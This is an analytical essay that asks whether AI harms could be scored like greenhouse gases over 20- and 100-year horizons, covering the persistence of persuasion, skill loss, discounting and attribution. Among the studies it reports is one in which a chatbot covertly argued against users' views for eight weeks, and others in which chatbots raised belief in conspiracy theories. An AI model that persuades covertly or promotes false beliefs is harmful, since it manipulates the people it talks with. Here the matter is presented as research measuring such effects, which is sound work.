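Persuasion is one of the few AI effects whose persistence researchers have measured directly. In a typical experiment, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement, and then a chatbot either tries to change their minds or discusses a neutral topic. They rate the statement again immediately afterwards and weeks or months later. The difference in ratings between the two groups is the persuasive effect.

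*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of AI's persuasive effect on British adults' political views lasted. Its first study had 29,560 participants. One month after people had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

The longest follow-up comes from another team with the same lead author. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants to rate their opinions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months), and 2,782 did so. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The confidence interval for the later figure is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.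 The effect of human persuaders had started at 7.3 points and was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the researchers found no remaining effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a slower decline over a shorter time in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which portrayed social media favourably to some of them. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 (about 60%) remained three weeks later. The margin of error is wide here too, so the share that remained could be anywhere from about an eighth to all of the effect.

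The main experiment, with 3,160 people, tested whether the effects of repeated persuasion build up. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations by the end, compared with 0.36 after a single open attempt at persuasion, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. This is weak evidence against accumulation in general, because the chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40% of those users.

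Two other studies found no fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, with no significant change after 10 days or two months. About 14% of participants dropped out before the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

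The journal *Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release from the journal's publisher, the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying he expected the findings not to change, and reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. In September 2026 the team added corrected files to its archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples are 748 people in the study with follow-ups and 1,346 in the other, and the summary still reports an effect lasting two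 months.

"No significant change" is also consistent with some fading. The margin on the two-month result is about 2.3 points either way. A loss of that size would be about a seventh of the effect, which implies a time constant of a little over a year if the decline were exponential. So the data fit both a belief change that lasts for life and one that disappears almost completely within a decade.

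Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults. A chatbot argued that certain acts were more or less immoral than the participants thought, and their judgements moved in the chatbot's direction. When 47 of them returned about two weeks later, their judgements had moved slightly further, but the further movement wasn't statistically significant. The study is too small and too short to show more than that the shift lasted beyond the day of the conversation.

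Changes in policy opinions apparently fade faster than changes in beliefs about conspiracies, though the experiments differ in other ways. If so, persuasion has no single decay rate, and an index that treated it as one component would combine effects that last for different lengths of time, like treating gases with different lifetimes as one gas.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which chatbots could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase. When people can correct a harm, how long it lasts depends partly on how quickly somebody notices it and whether they respond.

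### From ten months to 20 years

The longest of these follow-ups lasted 10 months. Twenty years is 24 times as long and a century is 120 times as long, so the measurements provide little evidence of how quickly AI harms fade over either period.

A single exponential can't fit both results on British political opinions. If it passed through 39% after one month, the midpoint of the range, it would leave less than 0.01% after ten months, but the figure for month 10 is 14%. The effect must fade quickly at first and then more slowly, as carbon dioxide does. Putting the two results on one curve is only an illustration, because they come from different experiments with different AI models.

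Many curves with that shape pass through both points. In the next table, one unit in the totals means the full initial effect lasting one year.

| What happens to the slow part | Left after 20 years | Total over 20 years | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fades with a time constant of 2 years | 0.001% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| It falls to 36% of its value with each tenfold increase in time | 3% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
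| It never fades | 14% | 2.9 | 14.1 |

All three curves fit the measurements, but their 100-year totals differ by a factor of 30. Whether the horizon matters also depends on the curve. The 20-year and 100-year totals are the same on the fastest-fading curve, while on the curve that never levels out at zero, the 100-year total is almost five times the 20-year total.

A larger sample would narrow the margin of error at month 10 but wouldn't show what happens by year 10. Only longer follow-ups can show that, and by the time they finish, people will be using different models in different ways.

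### Lost skills and software flaws

Studies of skill loss measure how much people's skills decline while they use AI, but a harm curve must also include how long the decline lasts after they stop.

The most discussed figures come from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). It followed experienced doctors who had begun to use an AI system that helps find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the system, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. But the study included only 19 doctors and didn't assign them at random, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination also didn't fall significantly, although a loss of skill would be expected to lower it.

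Even a clear result would not show how long the loss of skill lasts. To measure that, researchers would have to take the system away and retest the doctors after months of ordinary practice. The harm to patients could also last longer than the loss of skill, because a missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence, but over a much shorter time. In experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension, people who had used an AI assistant and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. The effect appeared after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, and it might be gone by the next morning or build up over years of daily use.

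*The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits an exponential forgetting rate to results from four fields and reports values from 0.002 to 0.047, a spread of about 25-fold. The spread seems to mix different units of time. The aviation and GPS navigation figures are monthly rates, but the highest value comes from students who scored 17% lower after four sessions with GPT-4, which works out at 0.047 *per session*. With the same formula, the colonoscopy result, a relative decline of 21% in 12 weeks, gives about 0.085 a month, over 40 times the aviation figure.

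Fitting a rate to one measured decline has a more basic problem, because curves of many shapes can pass through a starting point and one later point. If the doctors kept losing skill at 0.085 a month, they would find adenomas in fewer than 4% of examinations after two years, which is hard to believe of people who still examine patients every day. The decline would presumably slow or stop well before then, but a single fitted rate doesn't show when.

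Software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into a system, look more promising. A flaw stays usable on a machine until the developer releases a fix and the machine's owner installs it. Anyone who can scan the affected machines can count how many are still vulnerable each month and plot a real decay curve. The curve would differ greatly between products, since a phone usually updates itself while a factory controller may run the same software for decades. It could also change as AI tools speed up both attacks and repairs. And it wouldn't measure how long the harm lasts, because fixing a hospital's software doesn't undo an earlier theft of patient records.

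### Gas curves also come from models

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the curves for gases also depend partly on models. Nobody has tracked a labelled tonne of carbon dioxide for a century, and the standard curve is an average of model results.

Methane's lifetime depends on the surrounding air. Hydroxyl, a highly reactive molecule, removes most of the gas. Extra methane uses up some of the hydroxyl, so all the methane in the air lasts a little longer. Sarofim and Giordano used a lifetime of 12.4 years, from the previous IPCC assessment, and the newer figure is 11.8. They also note that the standard method is inconsistent, because its carbon dioxide curve includes the effect of warming on the carbon cycle but its methane lifetime leaves out the equivalent feedback.

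The curves for greenhouse gases depend on even more assumptions when they track economic damage. Sarofim and Giordano estimated the damage from a pulse of methane released in 2011, assuming that damage rises with the square of warming and in proportion to the size of the economy. The yearly damage peaks in 2032, falls until 2080 and then rises again, because by then the remaining warming fades by only about half a percent a year while the economy grows faster than that. So even for methane, the textbook case of a fading effect, whether the harm keeps fading depends on a forecast of economic growth.

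This reply is right that "known" is too strong for gases, but the errors in a standard GWP calculation are manageable. Changing methane's lifetime from 12.4 years to 11.8 lowers its total by 3% over 20 years and 5% over 100. The likely range for carbon dioxide's 100-year sum extends about a quarter above and below the central value. By contrast, the curves for persuasion, one of the better-measured AI harms, gave 100-year totals that differed thirtyfold.

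### Tarsney's yearly chance of cancellation

An analyst who can't measure how a harm fades could still estimate how likely something is to end it. The philosopher Tarsney built a model of this kind in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). He used it to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future, against the objection that such effects are too hard to predict. He made the objection precise by asking how long an action's effects can be expected to last.

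The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives his example of a donor who can spend a million dollars either on public health, for an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, or on research into preventing pandemics. The research will probably make no difference to whether humanity survives, but if it does, the benefit could last for a very long time.

Later events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, could cancel that benefit. Humanity might survive the pandemic because of the research and then die out from another cause. Or an unrelated development might have produced the same good outcome without the research. In either case, the donation makes no difference after that date.

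The model multiplies the value at stake in each future year by the probability that no such event has happened yet, and adds up the results. With a constant yearly chance p, this probability after t years is

S(t) = (1 − p)ᵗ

which has the same form as the exponential decay of methane. The next table applies it to a harm of one unit a year that would otherwise last forever.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | Probability that the harm remains after 20 years | After 100 years | Expected total over 20 years | Expected total over 100 years |
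|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 19.8 | 95.2 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 18.1 | 63.1 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 12.5 | 19.4 |

At 0.1% a year, extending the horizon from 20 to 100 years multiplies the expected total by 4.8, close to the maximum of five for a harm that never grows. At 5%, the same extension multiplies the total by only 1.5. Model B would still overtake model A within a century at 0.1% or 1%, but never at 5%.

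Tarsney's formula gives the probability that a harm still exists, whereas the percentages for gases give the share that remains. A result of 37% means there is a 37% chance that the whole harm persists and a 63% chance that it has ended. For carbon dioxide, a figure of 41% after 100 years means that 41% of the pulse is still in the air. The average over many similar harms would follow the curve, but a single case of lock-in would continue in full until something ended it.

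Tarsney also lets the value at stake change over time, so growth can outweigh the chance of cancellation. The same applies to harms. If a harm grows by 2% a year and has a 1% chance of ending each year, its expected size still rises by about 1% a year.

In a talk on the paper, Tarsney said that longtermism came out mostly robust to the objection, though the result seemed to depend heavily on very small probabilities of enormous payoffs. The model shows what follows from a given rate of cancelling events but doesn't measure that rate.

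### Why an assumed rate is different

Compilers of an AI index could use Tarsney's formula with an assumed rate, such as 1%, to publish scores for 20 and 100 years. However, two teams that chose 0.1% and 5% would get 100-year totals of 95 and 19 for the same harm, a fivefold difference. At the 5% rate, extending the horizon from 20 to 100 years multiplies the total by only 1.5, so the assumption about persistence would affect the score much more than the choice of horizon.

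An index's compilers might average over several cancellation rates to reflect their uncertainty. If they consider annual rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% equally likely, the probability that the harm remains is 72% after 20 years and 43% after 100. That probability falls by an average of about 1.6% a year over the first 20 years and less than 0.7% a year over the next 80, because a harm that has already lasted a long time is more likely to have a low cancellation rate. By year 100, the lowest rate accounts for 71% of the remaining probability. The long-horizon score would therefore depend mostly on the lowest rate the compilers considered and how likely they thought it was.

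Scientists can use observations to correct their estimate of how fast methane leaves the air. They have measured its concentration for more than three of its lifetimes, and they can check its removal rate against other gases that react with hydroxyl. If methane's true lifetime were 30 years instead of about 12, measured concentrations would not match known emissions.

The record of lasting AI harms is far too short for such a check. Suppose one began when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and nothing has ended it in the four years since. The probability of it lasting that long would be 99.6% at a cancellation rate of 0.1% a year, 96% at 1% and 81% at 5%, so its survival barely favours any of these rates. To tell 0.1% from 1% with any confidence, researchers would need to observe something like 50 comparable harms for 20 years. They could then expect about one cancellation at the lower rate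 and nine at the higher one.

The past two centuries provide larger samples for estimating the rate at which dictatorships or constitutions end. But using that rate for regimes that rely on AI assumes that the argument for lock-in is wrong. According to that argument, AI would remove the causes of those endings, such as the death of a ruler or a mutiny in the army.

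## Putting harms in one unit and assigning them to one model

Knowing exactly how every AI harm fades would not be enough to add up the harm done by one model. GWP also relies on a unit that all gases share, a reference gas, effects that grow in proportion to the amount released, a count of actual emissions, and a way to tell who emitted them. An AI index would need an equivalent of each. A way to assign harms to a model matters most here, because it largely determines whether the model's 20-year and 100-year totals differ.

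### Money, healthy life-years and expert grades

Every greenhouse gas changes the same physical quantity, radiative forcing. A death, a stolen pension, a leaked medical record and a rigged election share no such quantity, so somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit, since fraud losses and repair bills are already measured in it. Analysts would have to price everything else. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly ten million dollars or more, but no comparable figure exists for losing the ability to vote out a government.

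An index may not need an exact price, though. Suppose one model causes $50 billion more fraud than its rival, while the rival causes 10,000 more deaths. The rival ranks as worse if a death counts for more than $5 million (50 billion ÷ 10,000). This is the same kind of threshold as the one for the gas car. Anyone who accepts the regulators' figure, or even two-thirds of it, gets the same ranking. Using a threshold works for deaths and fraud, but not for a harm that nobody can price to within a factor of a hundred.

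Healthy life-years are the usual unit in health economics. A year of life lost counts as one, and a year in poor health as a fraction. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that judging AI by its effect on quality of life, rather than by lives lost, could change which risks people are willing to accept. The main objection to a health measure is that it mostly leaves out fraud, lost privacy and lost political control. A narrower index could still be useful for self-driving cars or medical AI, where deaths and injuries are the main concern.

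The choice of unit can also determine how much the horizon matters. Counted year by year, the death in the self-driving car example accounts for 20 lost life-years at the 20-year horizon and 40 at the 100-year horizon. But burden-of-disease statistics usually count all the lost years in the year of death, which gives 40 at both horizons. Compilers who adopted this standard health measure would remove most of the horizon's effect, perhaps without noticing.

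Experts can grade every kind of harm on one scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to grade 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The top grade meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

These definitions imply exchange rates between casualties and money. The top grade equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, about a hundredth of the regulators' value. The middle grade, "substantial", equates 1 to 99 casualties with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. An index that added up the grades would use these figures as prices, though nobody intended them that way. Saeri and colleagues warn that the definitions may not be equivalent, and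 that lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths. Moving it there would multiply its weight by a hundred, whereas switching between the 20-year and 100-year horizons changes methane's weight about threefold.

Grades also show which harm is worse but not by how much. Two risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, tied for the highest average severity at 3.49, although the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. Averaging the grades treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, and so would adding them up over 20 or 100 years.

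*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses severity grades instead of assigning exact sizes to individual harms. It measures how unevenly 1,498 incidents are spread across the grades for ten types of harm. This can help show which types need a closer look, but it doesn't produce a total.

The alternative is to attach a quantity to each grade. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels by number of deaths, then converts them into equivalent dollar damage and job losses. Compilers could add up harms on such a scale, but the total would depend on the same disputed exchange rates between deaths, dollars and jobs. Because these rates are published, critics can at least change them and see whether the ranking changes.

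### Whether an index needs a reference harm

Dividing every total by the same reference can't change the ranking at any one horizon, but it can change how the scores seem to move between horizons. In an invented example, model A causes 49 units of harm over 20 years and 50 units over 100 years, while model B causes 20 units over 20 years and 100 units over 100 years.

| Reference harm | A, 20 years | A, 100 years | B, 20 years | B, 100 years |
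|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, one unit a year | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brief, one unit in total | 49 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

A ranks as worse at 20 years and B at 100 years with either reference. But with the permanent reference, A's score falls by four-fifths as the horizon lengthens and B's stays the same. With the brief reference, A's score barely changes and B's rises fivefold. A company could pick whichever reference made its own model look better over the long run.

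An index that only ranks models could therefore do without a reference. If compilers wanted one to make the scores easier to understand, a death in a road accident would be a reasonable choice, because such deaths are common and most countries count them. Compilers would still need to work out how many road deaths equal a leaked database, whereas physicists can express methane in kilograms of carbon dioxide because they can already measure the forcing of both.

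### Thresholds and catastrophes

GWP assumes a pulse of emissions small enough that two kilograms have twice the effect of one. Some AI harms may also scale this way; for example, doubling the number of scam calls probably about doubles the number of victims.

When a catastrophe happens only past a threshold, the harm can't be assigned to models at a fixed amount per unit of strain they add. Suppose a payment system collapses when the strain from AI-assisted fraud exceeds 100 units, and ten models add 11 units each, for a total of 110. Without any one of them, the strain would have been 99 and the system would have survived. Each model is therefore responsible for a whole collapse, and adding up their contributions gives ten collapses when there was only one. With twelve such models, the strain is 132. Removing one leaves 121, so the system still collapses and no single model makes any difference.

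Uncertainty about the threshold can make expected harm proportional to strain again. For example, if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000 units, each extra unit of strain, whichever model it comes from, raises the chance of a collapse by 0.1 percentage points.

Adding the models' separate risks overstates the total when the risks are large and the catastrophe can happen only once, as with extinction. Two independent 1% chances combine to 1.99%, which is close to the sum of 2%, but two independent 60% chances combine to 84%, not 120%. The harm assigned to the second model therefore depends on how dangerous the first one is.

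The climate has thresholds as well, such as the point at which an ice sheet can no longer recover. GWP avoids most of the difficulty by measuring radiative forcing, which comes several steps before the damage. An AI index could also measure an earlier step, such as the number of successful cyberattacks, but it would not be measuring harm.

### Harm in tests and harm in the world

A greenhouse-gas total is calculated from tonnes emitted, while AI indices are mostly based on how models behave in tests or what companies do about safety. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) scores 18 models on material from 19 public benchmarks.

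To turn such a score into harm per year, an analyst would have to multiply four numbers:

1. how often people try to misuse the model
2. how often it helps them
3. how often they succeed because of that help
4. the damage each time

The total harm a model causes depends on how much it is used and how much harm it does per use. Tests mainly help estimate the harm per use, so a model that fails many tests but has few users could cause less total harm than a better-behaved one with hundreds of millions of users.

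Emissions totals often rest on a similar multiplication, such as gas produced times an assumed leakage rate, which can be badly wrong. But an aircraft flying over a gas field can measure the leak. The nearest equivalent for AI is a database of incidents. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* classifies 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity, among other things. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats databases built from news reports as a lower bound on actual harm, because authoritative figures rarely exist.

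Incident totals probably undercount gradual harms in particular, and these could matter most over 100 years. A journalist can report a deepfake scam much more easily than a slow loss of bargaining power among office workers. Of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues used, 567 involve malicious actors and only 24 fall under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Incident totals also miss newly released models, which have no incidents yet.

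### How long a model stays in use

How long a model causes harm is separate from how long each harm lasts, just as a power station's working life is separate from the lifetime of the gases it emits. A model that its developer withdraws after a year may leave behind stolen records that criminals exploit for decades, while another model may run for decades and cause only brief outages.

Companies are quite quick to retire hosted models, which users can reach only through a provider's servers. The next table shows the time from the date in each version's name to its retirement date, as listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* or OpenAI's equivalent list.

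| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |

Models can stay in use after these dates. Some cloud platforms set their own schedules for Claude models, and OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated access after a shutdown. Anthropic keeps the parameters of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

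Use of AI also continues after a model retires. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined how programmers changed open-source applications when a provider shut down the model they relied on. Where the programmers named a replacement, most chose a model from the same company, typically its designated successor, and only 8% switched to another provider. Kim didn't study criminals, but if they do the same, their attacks continue with another model.

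It is also not always clear which model was involved. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found that published research on language technology gave the exact version in only 14% of its mentions of closed models. Incident reports are presumably even less specific.

No company can set a final retirement date for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. Hosting sites can remove the files, which deters many casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release itself as irreversible.

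Old open-weight models remain installed on publicly exposed servers. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily over the year to February 2026 for such servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. The standard versions of Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data, at an average of about 1,400 and 1,700 addresses a day, respectively. The typical address was visible on only five days, but new addresses kept appearing with the same models installed. The scans recorded which models were installed, not what people did with them, and missed all private servers.

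But availability doesn't guarantee heavy use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked research use of 62 language models and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each successive release year, and release year predicted lifespan better than whether the model was open. Researchers generally want the newest model, but someone who has removed the safeguards from an old one may have less reason to switch.

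### When another model would have done the same

A model's counterfactual harm is the harm that would not have happened without it, so it depends on how soon a substitute becomes available. If someone uses Llama 3 for a scam in 2040, most of that harm probably won't be counterfactual, because many other free models will be able to do the same job.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates how far open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking skills. Two leading open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag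 of four months between January and May 2026.

These figures compare open models with closed ones. If a release is itself open, the relevant wait is until the next open model of similar ability, which can be much shorter. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1, which is also open-weight, and had nearly the same overall score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model enables 10 extra cyberattacks a month, each doing one unit of immediate damage. After nine months, which is longer than most of these estimates suggest, an equally capable model becomes freely available. Later attacks would have happened anyway, so the first model adds 90 attacks in total. Suppose also that one in ten of these attacks does a further 0.1 units of damage every year, for example by permanently exposing secrets. After the nine months, those nine attacks together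 add 0.9 units of damage a year.

| What the index counts | Total over 20 years | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate damage from every attack with the model, if they never stop | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Immediate damage from the 90 extra attacks | 90 | 90 |
| Immediate and lasting damage from the 90 extra attacks | 108 | 180 |

The first row grows fivefold between the horizons only because it includes attacks that would have happened without the model. Without those attacks, the 20-year and 100-year totals differ only because of lasting damage. If substitutes for two models became available equally soon, the models could still swap ranks if one caused more lasting damage per attack, but a model wouldn't rank worse at the longer horizon just because its files survive for a century.

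The argument depends on the substitute being as good as the original model for the same task. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities, and a model could be easy to replace for hacking but hard to replace for designing a pathogen. If no substitute appeared for ten years, the total in the example would be 1,200 extra attacks instead of 90.

### When a release speeds up the whole field

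The substitute might also have arrived later, or not at all, without the original release, because rivals can copy a new model's methods, train on its outputs or rush out their own models to keep up. In that case, the nine-month cutoff leaves out the part of the harm that the original release caused by speeding up later models.

This kind of harm can depend heavily on the horizon. Suppose the yearly harm from misuse across the field is rising by 24 units each year, and one release brings every later development forward by a month. Each following year then has 2 more units of harm than it would have had, which adds up to 40 units over 20 years and 200 units over 100 years. Over the longer horizon, the speed-up does more harm than the 90 extra attacks and their lasting damage combined.

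But if the field's yearly harm stops rising after ten years, a one-month speed-up adds no further harm after that, and its total is about 20 units over either 20 or 100 years. The 100-year figure therefore depends on whether AI misuse will still be growing late in the century, which nobody can forecast confidently.

In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave competitive dynamics, or racing between developers, the joint-highest severity score. That is evidence of concern about competition in general, but an index would need to know how many weeks or months a particular release saved. Estimating that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the release. A release could also help defenders find and fix flaws sooner, which would offset some of the harm.

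### Harm with several causes

Suppose a developer trains a model, a company offers it in an app with weak checks, and a criminal uses it to scam someone. If any of the three had acted differently, the victim would have kept their money. The counterfactual harm of each is therefore the full loss, and adding the three together counts that loss three times.

Companies' greenhouse-gas reports contain the same kind of double counting. A power station reports its emissions as direct, and its customers report the same tonnes as indirect. This is a problem only if someone adds the two together. An AI index could likewise assign the full loss to each developer, as long as it only compared developers with one another.

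The alternative is to divide the loss. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages the difference each party makes when it joins the others, across every possible order of joining. When all three parties are necessary for the loss, each is assigned a third. Not everyone would accept an equal split between a criminal and a software company, and expert opinion doesn't provide a different split. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks, but it rated responsibility for prevention and didn't divide blame for past harm.

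If every developer bore the same share of each loss, the share wouldn't affect the ranking. But the share differs between hosted and open-weight models, because a company that hosts its model can monitor use and ban criminals, while one that has published its parameters mostly can't. If compilers assigned half of each loss to the developer of a hosted model and a third to the developer of an open-weight one, the open-weight model could cause up to 50% more harm and still rank as safer. They could as reasonably assign the larger share to the open-weight developer, since publishing the parameters was a decision to give up control.

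## Cutting off at a year or discounting each year

An analyst who has a harm curve, a unit and a way to assign harm to one model still has to decide how much each future year counts. A time horizon ends the count abruptly at the cutoff. With a discount rate, a harm instead counts for a fixed percentage less with each year of delay. At a rate r, a harm in year t has the weight

1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm ten years away counts 74% as much as the same harm today, and one 100 years away counts 5% as much. The weight never reaches zero. Postponing a disaster from year 19 to year 21 lowers its weight by about 6% at this rate, but removes it from the total if the index stops counting at year 20.

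### The discount rates that match GWP-20 and GWP-100

Sarofim and Giordano worked out which discount rate each GWP horizon corresponds to. For pulses of methane and carbon dioxide of equal mass, they calculated the forcing, then the warming, then the economic damage in each later year. They discounted each year's damage at rates from 0.5% to 15% and added it up to 2500.

Dividing methane's total discounted damage by carbon dioxide's gives a ratio like a GWP. The matching horizon is the one at which methane's GWP equals this ratio. At a 3% discount rate, the ratio is about 25 under the central assumptions. That is slightly below methane's GWP-100, so the matching horizon is a little longer than a century, at 118 years. At a 7% rate, the matching horizon is 38 years. A higher discount rate, like a shorter horizon, puts more weight on the early decades, when methane does most of its damage.

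GWP-100 matches a discount rate of 3.3%, and GWP-20 matches a rate of 12.6%. Sarofim and Giordano repeated the calculation with 972 combinations of assumptions, including assumptions about future emissions and economic growth. The middle half of the results ranged from 2.7% to 4.1% for GWP-100 and from 11.1% to 14.6% for GWP-20.

US government agencies have used discount rates of 3% and 7% to evaluate regulations, and Sarofim and Giordano knew of no published climate analysis with a rate as high as the one GWP-20 implies. In *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather uses their result to argue that New York's climate law should switch from GWP-20 to GWP-100. He argues that cutting methane in place of carbon dioxide cools the planet only temporarily, and that the risk of crossing a tipping point depends largely on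 peak warming, which will probably come after 2050. This is his reply to supporters of GWP-20, who often say that fast cooling could prevent such a crossing. He also cites another study that matches GWP-100 to a rate of 3% but GWP-20 only to an unspecified rate above 7%, so the 20-year figure is less certain.

### Why these rates don't carry over to AI harms

A 20-year horizon and a 12.6% discount rate give methane about the same weight relative to carbon dioxide, but they can weight other pairs of harms differently. The match fails even for some greenhouse gases. At a 3% discount rate, no horizon gives nitrous oxide a GWP as high as its discounted damage would justify. GWP-100 is 15% too low for nitrous oxide and 38% too low for the very long-lived PFC-14.

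It also fails for the two invented AI models from earlier, A, whose harm is large but fades, and B, whose harm is small but permanent. The discounted totals below count each year's harm at the end of that year.

| Method | Model A | Model B | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year horizon | 49 | 20 | A |
| 12.6% a year | 29 | 8 | A |
| 100-year horizon | 50 | 100 | B |
| 3.3% a year | 42 | 30 | A |

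Switching the cutoff from 20 to 100 years reverses the ranking, but switching the discount rate from 12.6% to 3.3% does not, because B ranks as more harmful only at rates below about 2.2%. For this pair, the discount rates that give the same ratios as the 20-year and 100-year cutoffs are 6.7% and 1.1%.

Economic growth explains much of the difference from the climate figures. In Sarofim and Giordano's calculation, climate damage grows with the economy, so part of their discount rate offsets that growth. When they held the economy at a constant size, GWP-100 matched a discount rate of 1.2%, close to the 1.1% for A and B, whose harms don't grow either. Compilers of an AI index would have to decide which harms grow with the economy. Fraud losses might, because there is more money to steal, but the number of deaths from a given kind of accident might not.

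Discounting also doesn't always remove the need for a cutoff. If a harm grows by 5% a year and the discount rate is 3.3%, its discounted value still rises by 1.6% a year, so the total has no limit. The compilers would still have to choose a final year or assume that the growth stops.

### Permanent harms and late catastrophes

The choice between a cutoff and a discount rate matters most for harms that last forever or start late.

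| Harm | 20-year horizon | 12.6% a year | 100-year horizon | 3.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year, forever | 20 | 8 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 units, all in year 30 | 0 | 3 | 100 | 38 |
| 1 unit a year, forever, starting after year 30 | 0 | 0.2 | 70 | 11 |

The last row is the best simple model of extinction or permanent loss of control if an index counts the loss year by year. The middle row applies if the compilers instead assign the whole loss to the year of the catastrophe.

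A 20-year horizon gives a catastrophe in year 30 a score of zero however large it is, while a discount rate only reduces its weight. At 12.6% a year, it counts as much as a catastrophe today if it is 35 times as large, and at 3.3% it needs to be only 2.6 times as large. Suppose one model causes 1 unit of fraud losses a year forever, and another has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe of 100,000 units in year 30, an expected harm of 1,000 units. Over a 20-year horizon, the first model scores 20 and the second scores 0. At a 12.6% discount rate, the first scores 8 and the second scores 28. An index that includes extinction could therefore rank these models in opposite orders under two methods that treat methane almost identically.

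A horizon that moves forward with each annual edition can also make scores jump. If experts keep expecting a catastrophe in the same calendar year, 30 years after the first edition, then with a 20-year horizon it scores zero in the first ten editions and counts in full in the eleventh. Readers could easily mistake the jump for a sudden increase in danger. With a discount rate, the score would rise a little every year.

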